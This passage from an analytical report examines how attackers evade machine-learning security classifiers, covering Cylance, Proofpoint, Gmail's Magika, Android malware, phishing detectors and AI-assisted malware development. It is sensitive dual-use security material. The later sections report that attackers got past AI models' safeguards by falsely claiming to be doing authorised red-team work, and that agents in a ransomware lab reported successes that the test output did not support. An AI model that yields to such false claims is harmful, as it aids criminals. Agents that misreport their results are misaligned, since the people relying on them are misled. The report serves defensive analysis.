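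- The company's servers do everything, so the attacker sees only verdicts.

The last arrangement is the hardest to attack, but it requires users to send their files to the company. Privacy law and the amount of data make it impractical to send every file, so antivirus companies have good reasons to put part of the system where attackers can examine it.

In 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber examined Cylance's antivirus product in this way and found that the neural network it used to detect malware gave too much weight to certain text in a file. Even unsophisticated attackers could have exploited this weakness. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) explains that an attacker could get most known malware past the network by adding text to the file, without rewriting the program.

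The weakness probably came from an attempt to avoid false positives. SC Media reported that Cylance had made an exception for a popular video game. The researchers found that making malware resemble the game lowered its score.

Estimates of the method's success rate differ. According to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, it worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The CERT Coordination Center gives the reported success rate as about 85% and the rate in Cylance's own tests as 50%. Cylance also disputed the researchers' description of the bypass as "universal". Even at 50%, an attacker with a few different malicious programs could expect to get at least one past the classifier.

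Cylance released a patch three days after it learned of the problem. The patch removed the features that were easiest to manipulate, strengthened the model, and added checks for tampering. The CERT Coordination Center expected it to stop the published method and make similar ones harder to find. But the center thought the remaining features "almost certainly" still gave attackers enough freedom to evade the model, because researchers had fooled similar networks in image recognition. It said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files restricts attackers more than the structure of images does.

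Kaspersky found no comparable shortcut in its own test network. Its researchers, who had the network's parameters, got about 89% of the malicious files past it by working out a separate set of additions for each file. They then looked for one addition that would work on many files. In a version of the attack where individual additions succeeded on 73% of files, a single average addition succeeded on only 17%. Using several average additions, each for a different group of files, raised this to between 25% and 30%.

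Access to the parameters can therefore help an attacker find one flaw that works across many programs, or search for a way to disguise each file. Access to Cylance's parameters revealed a flaw of the first kind, which anyone could exploit until the company fixed it. Against Kaspersky's network, the attacker would have had to run a new search for most files. A program can automate such searches, but the attacker can't simply pass a short recipe to others.

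Access of this kind has become easier. Elze (2026), in *The Defensive Stack is Exposed*, writes for the security consultancy TrustedSec that the hard part was understanding security products rather than obtaining them. Copies turn up on university download sites and in customer trials, so a company's refusal to sell to researchers does little to stop criminals. Elze's team examined five commercial products with the help of AI, and work that had taken skilled people weeks took days. SpecterOps' *Accelerating EDR Evasion with LLM-Driven Analysis* (2026) reports that the firm has extracted rules, signatures and models from the products of every major vendor of endpoint protection, the software that guards individual computers.

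These reports suggest that the 4.1% in the 2023 survey is far too low for security software that runs on users' computers. Extracting a model does not guarantee evasion, though. Kaspersky, for example, backs up its network with other models, detection rules, data from its servers and human analysts.

### Scores that reached the user

A classifier's outputs can help attackers evade it even if the classifier itself never leaves the company's servers. Until September 2019, Proofpoint's email filter included its scores in the headers of emails, the technical lines that mail programs usually hide. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, explains that anyone who collected these scores could train a copy of the classifier. An attacker could use the copy to learn what improved an email's score, then write malicious emails that scored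 better.

Attackers can copy a filter with fewer queries if they see its scores rather than only its verdicts. Suppose a filter has a weight for each of 1,000 words and scores an email by adding the weights of its words to a starting value. Each score gives the attacker one equation, so 1,001 suitably varied emails are enough to work out every weight and the starting value. If the attacker sees only verdicts, finding each weight to within one part in 1,000 takes about ten queries by repeated halving, or about 10,000 in total. A real filter is more complicated and the copy would be only approximate, but Oliynyk and colleagues report that attackers build better substitutes from scores than from labels.

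Scores also help an attacker go unnoticed. A search that relies on verdicts usually gets many queries flagged, but even an innocent email's score contains information about the weights. So someone who received ordinary mail through the filter could have collected scores without sending anything suspicious.

Proofpoint's filter scored individual words, according to AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* records that researchers at the security firm Silent Break Security used their copy of the filter to get malicious emails past the live system. This was a professional exercise, so it shows that the attack was feasible but not that criminals used it.

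### The file sorter in Gmail

Sometimes a company publishes its model, so attackers don't need to copy or extract it. Google did this with Magika, the file-type model in Gmail. The release made possible the most detailed study so far of how much access helps someone attack a deployed system.

If Magika, the model that sorts files by type, mistakes a malicious PDF for a Windows program, the file may go to a scanner that looks for different signs and never reach the one most likely to catch it. The attacker then has to fool only Magika, which is much easier to fool than a specialised malware scanner.

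Gmail had good reasons to use Magika anyway. Google reported that it identified file types 12% better than earlier methods on a standard measure of accuracy, which let Gmail send 11% more files to specialised scanners for malicious documents. Its developers had said openly that they did not design it to withstand attacks. Nasr and colleagues think many security systems probably also depend on components that were not designed to resist attackers.

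Magika is fast partly because it reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. An attacker can ignore the rest. Even in a file of several megabytes, changing 13 of the bytes Magika reads alters almost 1% of its input, which is similar to the proportion that attackers change in experiments on other kinds of models.

### What the parameters were worth

Nasr and colleagues first attacked Magika without requiring the altered files to still work. They used 1,130 files, ten from each of the 113 types Magika could recognise. Changing fewer than three bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify more than half of the files, and changing five was enough for 90%.

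The 13-byte figure comes from a second test, in which each file had to keep its format so that ordinary software could still open it. The seven formats included PDF, Word, Excel and JavaScript. With more changes, the researchers succeeded on every file, though Office documents needed the most. The two tests used different files, so the increase from five bytes to 13 is only a rough measure of how much harder evasion is when the file must stay valid.

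All of these attacks used Magika's exact parameters. To find out how much the parameters had helped, the researchers considered a case in which Google kept the production model secret and published a retrained version with the same design and similar training data but different random starting values. When they developed evasions on one such substitute and changed ten bytes, 35% of the files fooled the target. With the target's own parameters, changing ten bytes had been enough for nearly all of them.

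The success rate falls because models make different errors, and an evasion may exploit one that the target doesn't make. An attacker can reduce this problem by training several substitutes and looking for a change that fools all of them, which is more likely to exploit an error that the target shares. In the experiments, even one extra substitute helped noticeably, and with many the attack became almost as effective as one on the target itself. Keeping the target secret therefore increased the computing the attacker needed but did not prevent the attack.

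An attacker with a single substitute could also send several altered versions of the same file. If each version had an independent 35% chance of evading detection, at least one of three would succeed about 73% of the time. The chances are probably not independent, because some files are harder to disguise than others. Gmail's scanners would also detect the malware in each failed version, which could draw attention to the sender.

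The researchers' results depend heavily on what the attacker has:

| Attacker's access | Files tested | Bytes changed | Success in fooling the file-type model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact parameters | 113 file types, files need not work | 5 | 90% |
| Exact parameters | Seven common formats, files must stay valid | 13 | 90% |
| One retrained substitute | 113 file types | 10 | 35% |
| 512 substitutes, against the secret-key defence described below | 113 file types | 50 | 20% |

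### Defences that more computing overcame

Nasr and colleagues tested several ways to make the production model differ from the public one, always assuming that the attacker knew which defence Google had chosen. Giving the production model a different internal structure made evasions carry over less often. Attackers could partly reverse this drop by training substitute models with many different structures.

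The researchers next kept secret which parts of a file the model read, which made an attacker with one substitute much less successful. But an attacker who trained up to 4,096 substitutes, each reading slightly different parts, could succeed more than 90% of the time. Sending test files to the real system could narrow down the possibilities and avoid some of that computing, but the provider might notice the tests.

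Another defence instead trained the public model to stay accurate but respond to small changes differently from the private model, so that studying it would mislead an attacker. The public model's accuracy barely changed, but this defence also became much less effective when the attacker trained more models in the same way.

Adversarial training, a different approach, includes altered files with the correct labels in the training data. It made the model more robust against small changes but less accurate on ordinary files. Accuracy fell from 99% to 97% when the training included changes of up to ten bytes, and below 90% when it included changes of up to 15. For a provider that scans a billion files a day, a fall from 99% to 97% would raise misidentified files from 10 million to 30 million a day.

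Adversarial training also protected the model only when attackers changed no more bytes than the limit used in training. Attackers who changed more succeeded almost every time. This is a serious weakness for files, because an attacker can often change many bytes without breaking the program. An attacker could train substitutes on altered files too, so the researchers did not pursue this defence further.

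### The secret key

The defence that Google finally deployed scrambles each file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. It uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally repeats its scrambling steps many times. The defence works as follows:

1. The system takes the 1,536 bytes that Magika would normally read and divides them into 96 blocks of 16 bytes.
2. It scrambles each block with the secret key. A change to one byte now affects other bytes in the same block, in a way that depends on the key.
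3. The model, which has learned from files scrambled with the same key, identifies the file type.

An attacker can train a substitute with another key, but the substitute will learn from differently scrambled data, so a change that misleads it will often reach the real model in a quite different form. There are also far too many possible keys to train a substitute for each one, whereas the number of choices for which bytes to read was limited.

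The scrambling has to be weak enough for the model to find patterns in the result. With full encryption, even the smallest change to a file would transform the block containing it, and the model could learn very little. Accuracy dropped significantly as the researchers added more rounds, so they settled on one, which takes less than a microsecond per file.

To test the defence, Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker 512 substitutes trained with different keys. Even after changing 50 bytes, the attacker succeeded only 20% of the time. Some of these successes may not have depended on the substitutes, because changing many bytes at random also caused errors. From this, they argue that the public version of Magika no longer gives attackers an advantage against the production model.

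As in cryptography, everyone may know how the defence works as long as the key stays secret, so the key has to stay on Google's servers. A product that made its decisions on the user's computer would have to include the key, and anyone who could extract the model could probably extract the key too.

Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could still succeed with both the key and the parameters, or by making a very large number of queries to the real system, although a query monitor might detect the latter. They also doubt that the method would work as well for harder tasks. The model can still recognise file types after scrambling, perhaps because they differ in obvious ways, but the signs that separate malicious programs from benign ones may be too subtle to remain detectable.

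### From a misidentified file to delivered malware

Nasr and colleagues got one malicious PDF through Gmail as a proof of concept, but fooling Magika was not enough. Some of Gmail's rules choose a scanner without relying on Magika, so the researchers also sent the file in an unusual form that avoided those rules. They report no success rate for the complete system.

The unusual form also made the file less useful to an attacker. It opened normally on one version of Linux, but on other systems the recipient might have had to take an extra step first. A suspicious recipient might have refused, so the attacker would have needed to deceive them too. The test also started with a file that popular antivirus scanners already missed, so it left out the work of getting past them.

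Nasr and colleagues checked that the files in this demonstration kept their malicious function, but they did not check this for every format they tested. This matters because a valid file will open but may no longer do the damage the attacker intended.

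## Whether an evasive object still works for the attacker

An attacker who knows which feature values would fool a classifier still has to produce a real object with those values. Malware authors and phishers can't remove the code that steals files or the form that collects passwords. The argument that evasion is unavoidable assumes that the changed object still causes harm. How often it does depends on how attackers can change programs and web pages, and on how people react to the changed versions.

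### Four conditions for a real object

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four conditions that an altered object has to meet:

- The attacker must be able to make the changes. Anyone can set the pixels of a picture independently, but someone altering a program may only be able to add code safely.
- The object must keep its function. Researchers can check this by running an altered program, or they can allow only changes that cannot affect what it does.
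- The object must be plausible. An app should look like a real app, and a PDF should open in an ordinary reader.
- The changes must survive preprocessing, such as compressing a picture or stripping unused code from a program before the classifier sees it.

Preprocessing matters because some evasions rely on features that a defender can easily discard. In one attack on detectors of malicious PDFs, researchers found that the presence of font objects in a file strongly affected the verdict, although fonts have nothing to do with malice. Attackers can exploit such a feature easily, but it is also among the first things a defender changes when improving the model.

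Meeting the four conditions usually alters more features than the attacker intended. If x stands for the original features, δ for the intended change and η for the side effects, the finished object has the features

x + δ + η.

Suppose a classifier flags every app that scores above 0, and a malicious app scores 3. Adding a component typical of benign apps should lower the score by 4, to −1. But the component needs supporting code, whose features raise the score by 2. The finished app scores 1, so the classifier still flags it. Side effects like this can also lower the score, which helps the attacker, but the attacker generally can't calculate them in advance.

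Altering malware to evade one classifier can cause another to detect it. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* describes running several malware-altering tools on tens of thousands of malicious Windows programs and scoring the results with EMBER, an open classifier from 2018. EMBER missed 3,001 of these programs in their original form but flagged them after they were altered. Nearly all of them came from one tool that had targeted a different classifier.

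Pierazzi and colleagues prove two results about turning altered features into real objects. A working attack can exist only if some permitted change to the features would fool the classifier. If such a change exists and the attacker can also build an object for every permitted combination of features, a working attack must exist. Attackers can come close to building all these objects for images, but not for programs. A proof that no permitted change to the features fools a malware detector would therefore rule out evasion by real programs too, but an attack that changes only the features doesn't show that a working program could evade the detector.

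### Android apps that pass and still start

Some early attacks on malware detectors did not meet the conditions. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, one earlier method for disguising Android malware broke most of the apps it altered, typically after ten or more changes, and evading a hardened detector took more than 50 changes. A method for Windows malware kept programs working but left traces that program analysis could find without machine learning.

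Pierazzi and colleagues then designed an attack to meet all four conditions. It copies pieces of code from benign apps into a malicious one, where they never run. The malicious code is unchanged, so the app should behave as before. They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the target, a linear classifier called DREBIN that checks which permissions, web addresses and other components an app contains. They also attacked a hardened version of DREBIN, which spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features.

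The researchers used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. Their attack got 100% of the detected malicious apps past each of the two classifiers, excluding apps on which the underlying analysis tool crashed. Inserting the code took less than 100 seconds in most cases and never more than about 33 minutes. The altered apps still launched when the researchers installed and started them on a simulated phone. The researchers did not test each malicious function, so the evidence that all of them survived comes from the design of the attack.

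The hardened classifier forced the attacker to change more features, but this created little extra work because a single piece of copied code adds many features. In general statistics, the apps that evaded the hardened classifier differed little from those that evaded the ordinary one, and the vast majority stayed within the normal range for benign apps. The hardened classifier's designers had measured its protection by counting changed features, which therefore overstated how much protection it gave.

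Hardening also made the classifier miss more unmodified malware. Of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test, the ordinary classifier missed 622 and the hardened one missed 1,844. An attacker who changed nothing would have been about three times as likely to get past the hardened version.

Both classifiers examine an app without running it, which is an important limit on the attack. The added code never runs, so a detector that monitors the app's behaviour should record the same malicious actions as before.

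An extended version of the study uses 150,000 apps from 2016 and 2018 and again reports evading both classifiers, taking a few minutes per app on average. It replaces the condition about preprocessing with a requirement to leave no artefacts, or traces that reveal the tampering. It also tests a defence, adversarial training on altered malware. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues (2024), who include several of the same researchers, write that the value of this defence against real malware is still poorly understood. They attribute this partly to studies that overlook the nature of malware or examine the realism of altered samples in isolation.

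### The cheapest way past a phishing detector

The Android attack took little computing time, but some changes need things that a computer can't supply, such as a web domain that has existed for years. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, give each change a price and calculate the minimal evasion cost of phishing pages, the lowest total price of changes that gets a detected page past the classifier. Each feature has the value −1 if it looks suspicious, 0 if it is neutral and +1 if it looks legitimate. The attacker can only move features upwards, at these costs:

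| Kind of feature | Examples | From −1 to 0 | From −1 to +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | The page's links, its form, its security certificate | 1 | 2 |
| Partly tied to the domain | Length of registration, presence in Google's index | 3 | 6 |
| Infrastructure | Age of the domain, visitor traffic | 4 | 8 |

For example, a simple classifier might add up three values for a page, one each for its links, certificate and domain age, and pass any page with a total of at least −1. A page with all three values at −1 starts at −3, so it does not pass.

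1. Making the links neutral costs 1 and raises the total to −2, so the classifier still detects the page.
2. Making the certificate neutral as well costs another 1 and raises the total to −1, so the page passes at a total cost of 2.
3. Making the domain look old would also raise the total from −3 to −1, but at a cost of 8.

No change that costs 1 is enough by itself, so the minimal evasion cost is 2.

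Allagan and colleagues applied this method to a standard collection of 11,055 websites, each described by 30 features. They trained four types of model and chose 300 phishing pages that all four detected. For each page, a program tried combinations of changes in order of increasing cost until one evaded detection, which guaranteed that it found the lowest-cost combination that worked.

| Model | Accuracy without attack | Median minimal evasion cost | Share of changes made to the three most-changed features |
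|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.7% | 2 | 96% |
| Random forest | 95.0% | 2 | 84% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 95.3% | 2 | 89% |
| XGBoost | 96.5% | 2 | 82% |

For the typical page, evading the most accurate model took no larger a budget than evading the least accurate one. A budget of 4 was enough for nearly every page. For each model, more than 80% of the changes were to three features. For the gradient-boosted trees, these were the links, the certificate and the form.

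An attacker could do almost as well without an exhaustive search. The researchers simulated attackers who could make only 50, 100 or 500 queries and took the best available step each time. With a cost budget of 2, the share of pages on which evasion failed was at most 8 percentage points higher than with the exhaustive search. A limit of a few hundred queries would therefore have given these detectors little protection.

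Allagan and colleagues then trained models on eight features, mostly infrastructure, and assumed that a phisher could not make an infrastructure feature look fully legitimate in time. For the three models built from decision trees, 17% to 19% of the pages could no longer evade detection within the budget of 18. The certificates for these pages already looked legitimate, so the phisher had no low-cost improvement left to make. The median cost of evasion for the other pages was still 2, and every page could still evade the logistic regression. Using fewer features also reduced the tree-based models' accuracy from 95–97% to about 90%.

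### What the cost floor proves

Allagan and colleagues generalise these results into what they call a cost floor. Let c_min be the cost of the cheapest possible change. If a single change at that cost gets a share α of the detected pages past the classifier, then at least a share α of the detected pages have a minimal evasion cost of c_min or less. They infer that no classifier can raise the cost for that share of pages above c_min unless the defender changes the features or makes the changes more expensive.

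The first statement is true almost by definition, because its conclusion, that certain pages can be disguised at low cost, restates its assumption. Allagan and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is elementary and say their contribution is showing that α is large in practice. With all 30 features, however, α was only 0.31. The proposition therefore accounts for the 31% of pages with a disguise cost of 1, but it doesn't explain the median cost of 2, which is an experimental result for four models trained on the same data.

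The inference about all classifiers is also too strong, because α depends on the classifier. A defender could use the same 30 features but pass only pages on long-established domains. A phisher with a new domain would then need a change with a cost of 8. But that classifier would block every legitimate new website, so nobody would deploy it. The cost of evasion is low partly because defenders have to avoid false positives, a constraint the proposition leaves out.

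The costs are stylised, not measured amounts of money. One unit stands for a change that a phisher can make within a day, and four units stand for one that takes several weeks. When the researchers doubled the cost of surface changes, the median cost doubled to 4, as expected. They argue that the order of the costs matters more than their size. But even the order could be wrong for some attackers, because a phisher who breaks into an old, respectable website gets its age and traffic immediately.

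The collection of websites dates from 2015 and lacks signals that newer detectors use, such as how closely a page resembles a brand's real site. Allagan and colleagues accept that the figures may not apply to current detectors.

The study describes its estimates as conservative because it lets the attacker only remove suspicious signs, and any further option could only lower the cost. That reasoning is correct, but the study changes lists of features without building a page, so it assumes that a phisher can make each change separately, without side effects, and that the page still works afterwards. A phisher who makes a form look more legitimate, for example, must still receive the password entered in it. If such requirements rule out some of the low-cost changes, the true cost is higher than the estimate.

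Tests on actual pages suggest that easy changes are less effective than these calculations imply. *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) tested 12 attacks on each of 18 phishing detectors. The realistic attacks, which a phisher could easily carry out by editing the website, reduced the detectors' performance by 3% to 10%. Against some detectors, the most realistic attacks had no statistically significant effect. Allagan and colleagues' attacker could choose the best changes for each page and set the features directly, which probably explains much of the difference.

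*SpacePhish* still considers cheap attacks a threat because phishers can easily afford them. It doubts that many would pay for more elaborate ones, since a page that gets past the detector earns nothing until a visitor believes it.

### Whether people still fall for altered pages

Altering a phishing page to fool a detector may make it less convincing to victims. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 470 people in the United States. Each participant saw screenshots of 15 pages, seven legitimate and eight phishing, and rated how legitimate they looked. Half of the participants saw unaltered phishing pages. The other half saw four phishing pages that the researchers had altered to evade their own detector, and four real phishing pages from the set of 100 that had confused the commercial phishing detector in 2022.

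| Phishing page | Share of answers that recognised it as phishing |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 51% |
| Altered with small images at the bottom, a visible password or a new background | 50% to 56%, depending on the change |
| Real pages that had confused a commercial detector | 63% |
| Altered with spelling mistakes | 85% |

Three of the four laboratory alterations made no statistically significant difference to people's judgement, even though some of the alterations were large. Only three of 89 detailed comments on pages with a new background mentioned the background, while 69 of 93 comments on pages with spelling mistakes mentioned the mistakes. People can therefore overlook a large visual change but become suspicious because of a small error in the text.

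Even a clumsy alteration can help a phisher. Suppose a detector blocks 98% of unaltered phishing pages, as Yuan and colleagues' did, and nobody sees a blocked page. If a phisher sends 100 people to unaltered pages, two of them see a page and about one fails to recognise it as phishing. If spelling mistakes got every page past the detector, all 100 would see one and about 15 would be fooled. The mistakes would therefore fool more people than unaltered pages do if they got more than about 7% of the pages through. If an alteration got every page through and people overlooked it, about 50 of the 100 would be fooled.

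Participants recognised the real evasive pages as phishing more often than the unaltered ones, but the suspected tricks may not be the reason. The real evasive pages were different pages by different phishers, and they covered only eight of the 15 brands in the study. The researchers had no versions of the same pages without the tricks, so they could not rule out that the pages were less convincing because their makers were careless.

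Someone who fails to recognise a phishing page in a screenshot would not necessarily hand over a password. Yuan and colleagues told participants that the study was about phishing, which probably made them more alert than they would be at home. But the screenshots left out the web address, which might have helped some people recognise phishing, and nobody could click on anything. These effects bias the results in different directions, so the comparison between altered and unaltered pages is more reliable than the percentages themselves.

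In an earlier study, Draganovic and colleagues (2023) came closer to everyday conditions by not telling participants that they were in a phishing exercise. They used 18 pages that had got past one component of a real detector. But as Yuan and colleagues point out, the study included no ordinary phishing pages for comparison, so it can't show whether evading the detector made a page less convincing. Yuan and colleagues also suspect that participants' answers were less reliable because they didn't know the study's purpose.

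### Generated malware against commercial antivirus engines

Malware doesn't have to look convincing in the same way, but it has to get past the victim's antivirus product, which is usually stronger than the open classifiers that researchers attack. In May 2026, *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* compared the two kinds of detector. The researchers altered malicious Windows programs with five automated tools and kept the version of each program that best evaded EMBER, an open classifier. About 95% of the 43,954 programs that EMBER had originally detected now evaded it.

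The researchers then checked altered files on VirusTotal. They looked separately at ten engines from products that had done well in a recent independent test, and most resisted the altered files, although a few were less resistant. Some of the other engines missed many of the files that most of the tools produced. The researchers did not name the vendors.

The near-total success against EMBER is therefore weak evidence that the tools would evade leading products. EMBER was also an easy target, since it detected only 42% of the unaltered programs in one of the two collections. A newer classifier, trained on the EMBER2024 data, detected 98% of the same programs, and the tools had much less success against it.

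The study also cites an earlier test in which a tool trained to evade EMBER did so with 54% of files, but evaded commercial engines with only 2% on average. Random changes did better, at about 12%. The trained tool seems to have learned weaknesses particular to EMBER.

The test doesn't show that the leading products would resist an attacker who concentrated on them, because none of the tools in the 2026 comparison had trained against a commercial product. The developers of one tool had previously reported evading two commercial products with 93% and 99% of files. An installed product could also catch files that its engine on VirusTotal missed, because that engine may lack protections that customers receive, such as running a suspicious file on the company's servers.

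The researchers did not check whether the altered programs still worked. The tools are supposed to preserve a program's function, but bugs sometimes break it. One tool also had more obvious failures, returning the same output for different programs in 2,475 cases and the original file unchanged in 502. The researchers excluded these files, but others could be broken without any such sign. If some of the remaining programs no longer run, the share of successful evasions is lower than the share of files that passed.

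### When the constraints stop an attacker

If a classifier relies on signs produced by the harmful action itself, an attacker can't remove those signs and keep the object working. Ransomware, for example, must eventually encrypt the victim's files, however much harmless code the attacker adds. A detector that observes the encryption in time has evidence that the added code can't remove. It may still miss the program if encryption starts only after the observation ends, or if legitimate backup software behaves similarly.

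Most classifiers also rely on signs that have little to do with the harm. An app can still work with added code that never runs, and a fake login page collects passwords equally well with a different background. In these cases, the constraints mainly rule out careless changes. The attacker may have to discard versions that crash, leave obvious traces or contain spelling mistakes, but needs only one suitable version.

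Time limits affect mass phishers more than attackers preparing a single intrusion. Allagan and colleagues cite a study in which the median phishing campaign lasted less than 21 hours, so a mass phisher can't wait months for a new domain to age. Someone preparing a single intrusion can register the domain well in advance, run the altered program to make sure it works, and start again if it doesn't. But a mass phisher can drop a page that is hard to disguise and use another. In Allagan and colleagues' test with mostly infrastructure features, about four fifths of the pages could still get past even the tree-based models.

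## Whether AI tools make evasion cheap enough to be common

It takes a person a long time to alter a program, check that it still runs and start again if it doesn't. In the earlier calculation, an evasion took 12 days of an expert's time and so cost $6,000, far more than a spammer would gain from it. AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and work through a task in many steps, may be able to do much of this work for a few dollars. Ordinary criminals could then afford evasions that used to be worthwhile only against a single valuable target.

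### Costs that AI can and cannot lower

An attacker developing an evasion has to read about known techniques, alter a malicious program and test the new versions against a security product. AI agents can help with all of this because it happens on computers the attacker controls. They help less with things the attacker needs from others, such as accounts, an old web domain or an email provider's trust. They also can't undo the consequences of detection, such as closed accounts or losing access to the victim's network.

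Cisco's security research group, Talos, found an example in records of attackers' conversations with AI models. An experienced bulk-mail operator with modest programming skills had AI build and run most of a mailing platform. But the emails failed a standard check of the sender's identity throughout the recorded period, and Gmail eventually limited how fast it accepted them. A better engineer, human or AI, could have fixed that fault, but Gmail would still have controlled how much mail it accepted from a sender it had little reason to trust.

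The same records suggest that AI adds to an attacker's skill more than it replaces it. Novices got tools that worked but did little and that they couldn't improve, while advanced users built highly effective platforms for breaking into systems. All of these attackers were careless enough to leave their records behind, so the most skilled are probably underrepresented.

### The price of a version that passes

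Making new versions of a malicious program is now cheap. In *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026) used a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write many programs that behaved identically. When they gave the model a history of its earlier versions, the new ones differed so much in structure that some machine-learning classifiers could not reliably group them. Each validated version cost between $0.41 and $0.73.

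However, the model never changed the boundaries between the program's modules, so a single signature for those boundaries detected every version, even though the versions looked very different by one measure. A defender would first have to find one version to write the signature, and a different set-up might change the boundaries too.

Criminals could already buy help with evasion before AI agents could provide it. *Crypted Hearts*, from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a service that launched in February 2024 and charged $20 to disguise one malicious file. Sophos' *Inside Shanya, a packer-as-a-service fueling modern attacks* reports that ransomware groups have partly replaced it with a newer service. Expert labour may be scarce, but one expert can serve many customers. For those customers, AI has to compete with a price of $20 a file rather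 than the cost of 12 days of an expert's time.

The cost of making a version is also different from the cost of getting one past a product. If each version has the same chance of passing, the average cost of a successful one is

(cost of making a version + cost of testing it) / share of versions that pass.

Suppose each version costs $0.60 to make and $0.40 to test, and 5% of versions pass. A successful version then costs an average of $1 / 0.05 = $20, the same as the disguise service charged per file. If one signature catches every version, making more does not help, however little each one costs.

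The share of attempts that evade detection varies widely across experiments. In mid-2025, a researcher at the security firm Outflank trained a model to write malware that could evade Microsoft Defender. It succeeded about 8% of the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender*. Windows Central reports that the training cost $1,500 to $1,600 and the project took about three months. At an assumed rate of $500 a day, about 60 working days of the researcher's time would cost $30,000, far more than the computing.

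A year later, *Mutate to Bypass* (2026) reported success rates from 13% to 90% for a group of cooperating agents, depending on the product and the malicious program, with 30 runs for each combination. The two experiments used different products and methods, so comparing them doesn't measure progress precisely. But even an 8% success rate means about one success in every 12 or 13 attempts, which is a small obstacle for an attacker who can test privately.

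### A ransomware group's test lab

Attackers can try to get that privacy by installing security products on their own computers. Sophos's *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection*, published in June 2026, describes a lab set up this way, which the company linked to known ransomware attacks and data theft. The attacker set up several virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. One ran Sophos's product, another ran CrowdStrike's, and a third had no such protection, presumably so that the attacker could check whether a program that failed had been blocked or simply didn't work.

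Several AI agents divided the work. One set the rules for the others, another tested tools against the security products, and the rest did jobs such as preparing machines and writing documentation. The attacker also told the agents to extract techniques from published security research and try them. The project produced nearly 80 modules, which tested more than 70 techniques. Sophos thinks the attacker probably presented the project as authorised "red team" work to get around the model's safeguards. Cisco Talos found that simply claiming permission was often enough to do this.

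The lab reduced the work of reading, programming and testing, but people still directed it and reviewed the results. It is unclear how well the modules worked. The agents first reported that many attempts failed and later that almost all succeeded, but the recorded test output doesn't necessarily support the later reports. Rafe Pilling, Sophos's director of threat intelligence, said in Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* that hallucinations, a model's false but confident statements, probably contributed to the discrepancy.

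If an agent wrongly reports success, an attacker who trusts the report may run a program that raises an alarm on the victim's network and ends an intrusion that took weeks to prepare. An attacker who checks every result instead saves less labour by using the agent.

Sophos discovered the lab because an unfamiliar computer had registered under a customer's account and was raising alerts about files in a test folder. Security products often report to their makers, so each failed test can alert the maker, as a flagged query would. *TA Phone Home* (Thomas, Cruz and Dinh, 2025) describes an earlier case in which an extortionist exposed their toolkit by testing tools against an old version of Palo Alto Networks' product on a virtual machine.

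An attacker could keep tests private by disconnecting the lab from the internet. But products such as Kaspersky's also rely on data from the company's servers, so a file that passes an offline test might still be detected on a victim's connected computer. The attacker must therefore choose between a realistic test that the vendor may notice and a private test of only part of the product. No one knows how many attackers manage this well, because vendors mostly learn about attackers who expose their own labs.

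### Two counts that seem to disagree

If AI has made evasion cheap, evasive malware should be turning up on victims' computers. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) found little sign of this, since only 12 of the 405 AI-linked files it studied had appeared on computers that Unit 42's company protects. Arctic Wolf, another security company, measured detection instead, and reported that signature-based antivirus products had detected none of the malicious content in 39% of its much larger collection.

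| | Unit 42 | Arctic Wolf |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 405 | 22,331 |
| Reason for including a file | AI played a part in how it worked, how it spread or what it was called | It matched patterns typical of AI-written code or of programs that call an AI model |
| Question | Did this exact file appear on a protected computer? | Did signature-based antivirus detect it when it was collected? |
| Period | December 2024 to June 2025 | February 2025 to February 2026 |
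| Result | 3% appeared | 39% had no detections |

Both results could be true of the same files. Out of 1,000 AI-linked files, signature scanners might miss 390 on the day someone uploads them to a repository. Perhaps only 30 would reach a protected computer, where other defences could stop them all.

Arctic Wolf's 39% does not measure successful evasion. A new file often has no signature because nobody has studied it yet, and signatures are only the first layer of a modern product. In laboratory tests of a subset of the files, Arctic Wolf's own product, which uses machine learning, blocked most of them before they could run. Some of the AI-written programs could not have harmed anyone because they tried to load a Windows hacking tool as if it were a Python library and crashed before reaching any malicious code.

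Unit 42's 3% is equally weak evidence that AI-assisted evasion is rare. Its collection included research demonstrations and ordinary malware with "ChatGPT" in the file name, which lowered the share likely to appear in real attacks. Unit 42 also searched for exact digital fingerprints, so if an attacker uses AI to make a slightly different file for every victim, the search finds none of them. The report came out in August 2026, but its records from protected computers ended in June 2025, so they can't show what attackers have done with newer models.

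Both collections also leave out anyone who used AI without leaving a recognisable sign. Arctic Wolf's rules looked for features such as tutorial-style comments and emoji in the code. A careful attacker would delete these, and the finished program might then look like one written without AI.

All 12 files that Unit 42 found on protected computers raised alerts. Seven were versions of one ransomware program that its makers had built within six days, so faster development hadn't made them harder to detect. The most widespread file was a fake recipe app that appeared in more than 50 organisations. Static detection missed it at first because it had a valid digital signature, not because AI had disguised its code, and an attacker has to obtain the certificate for such a signature from someone else. Behavioural analysis and a later check on the vendor's servers then led the product to block the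 app.

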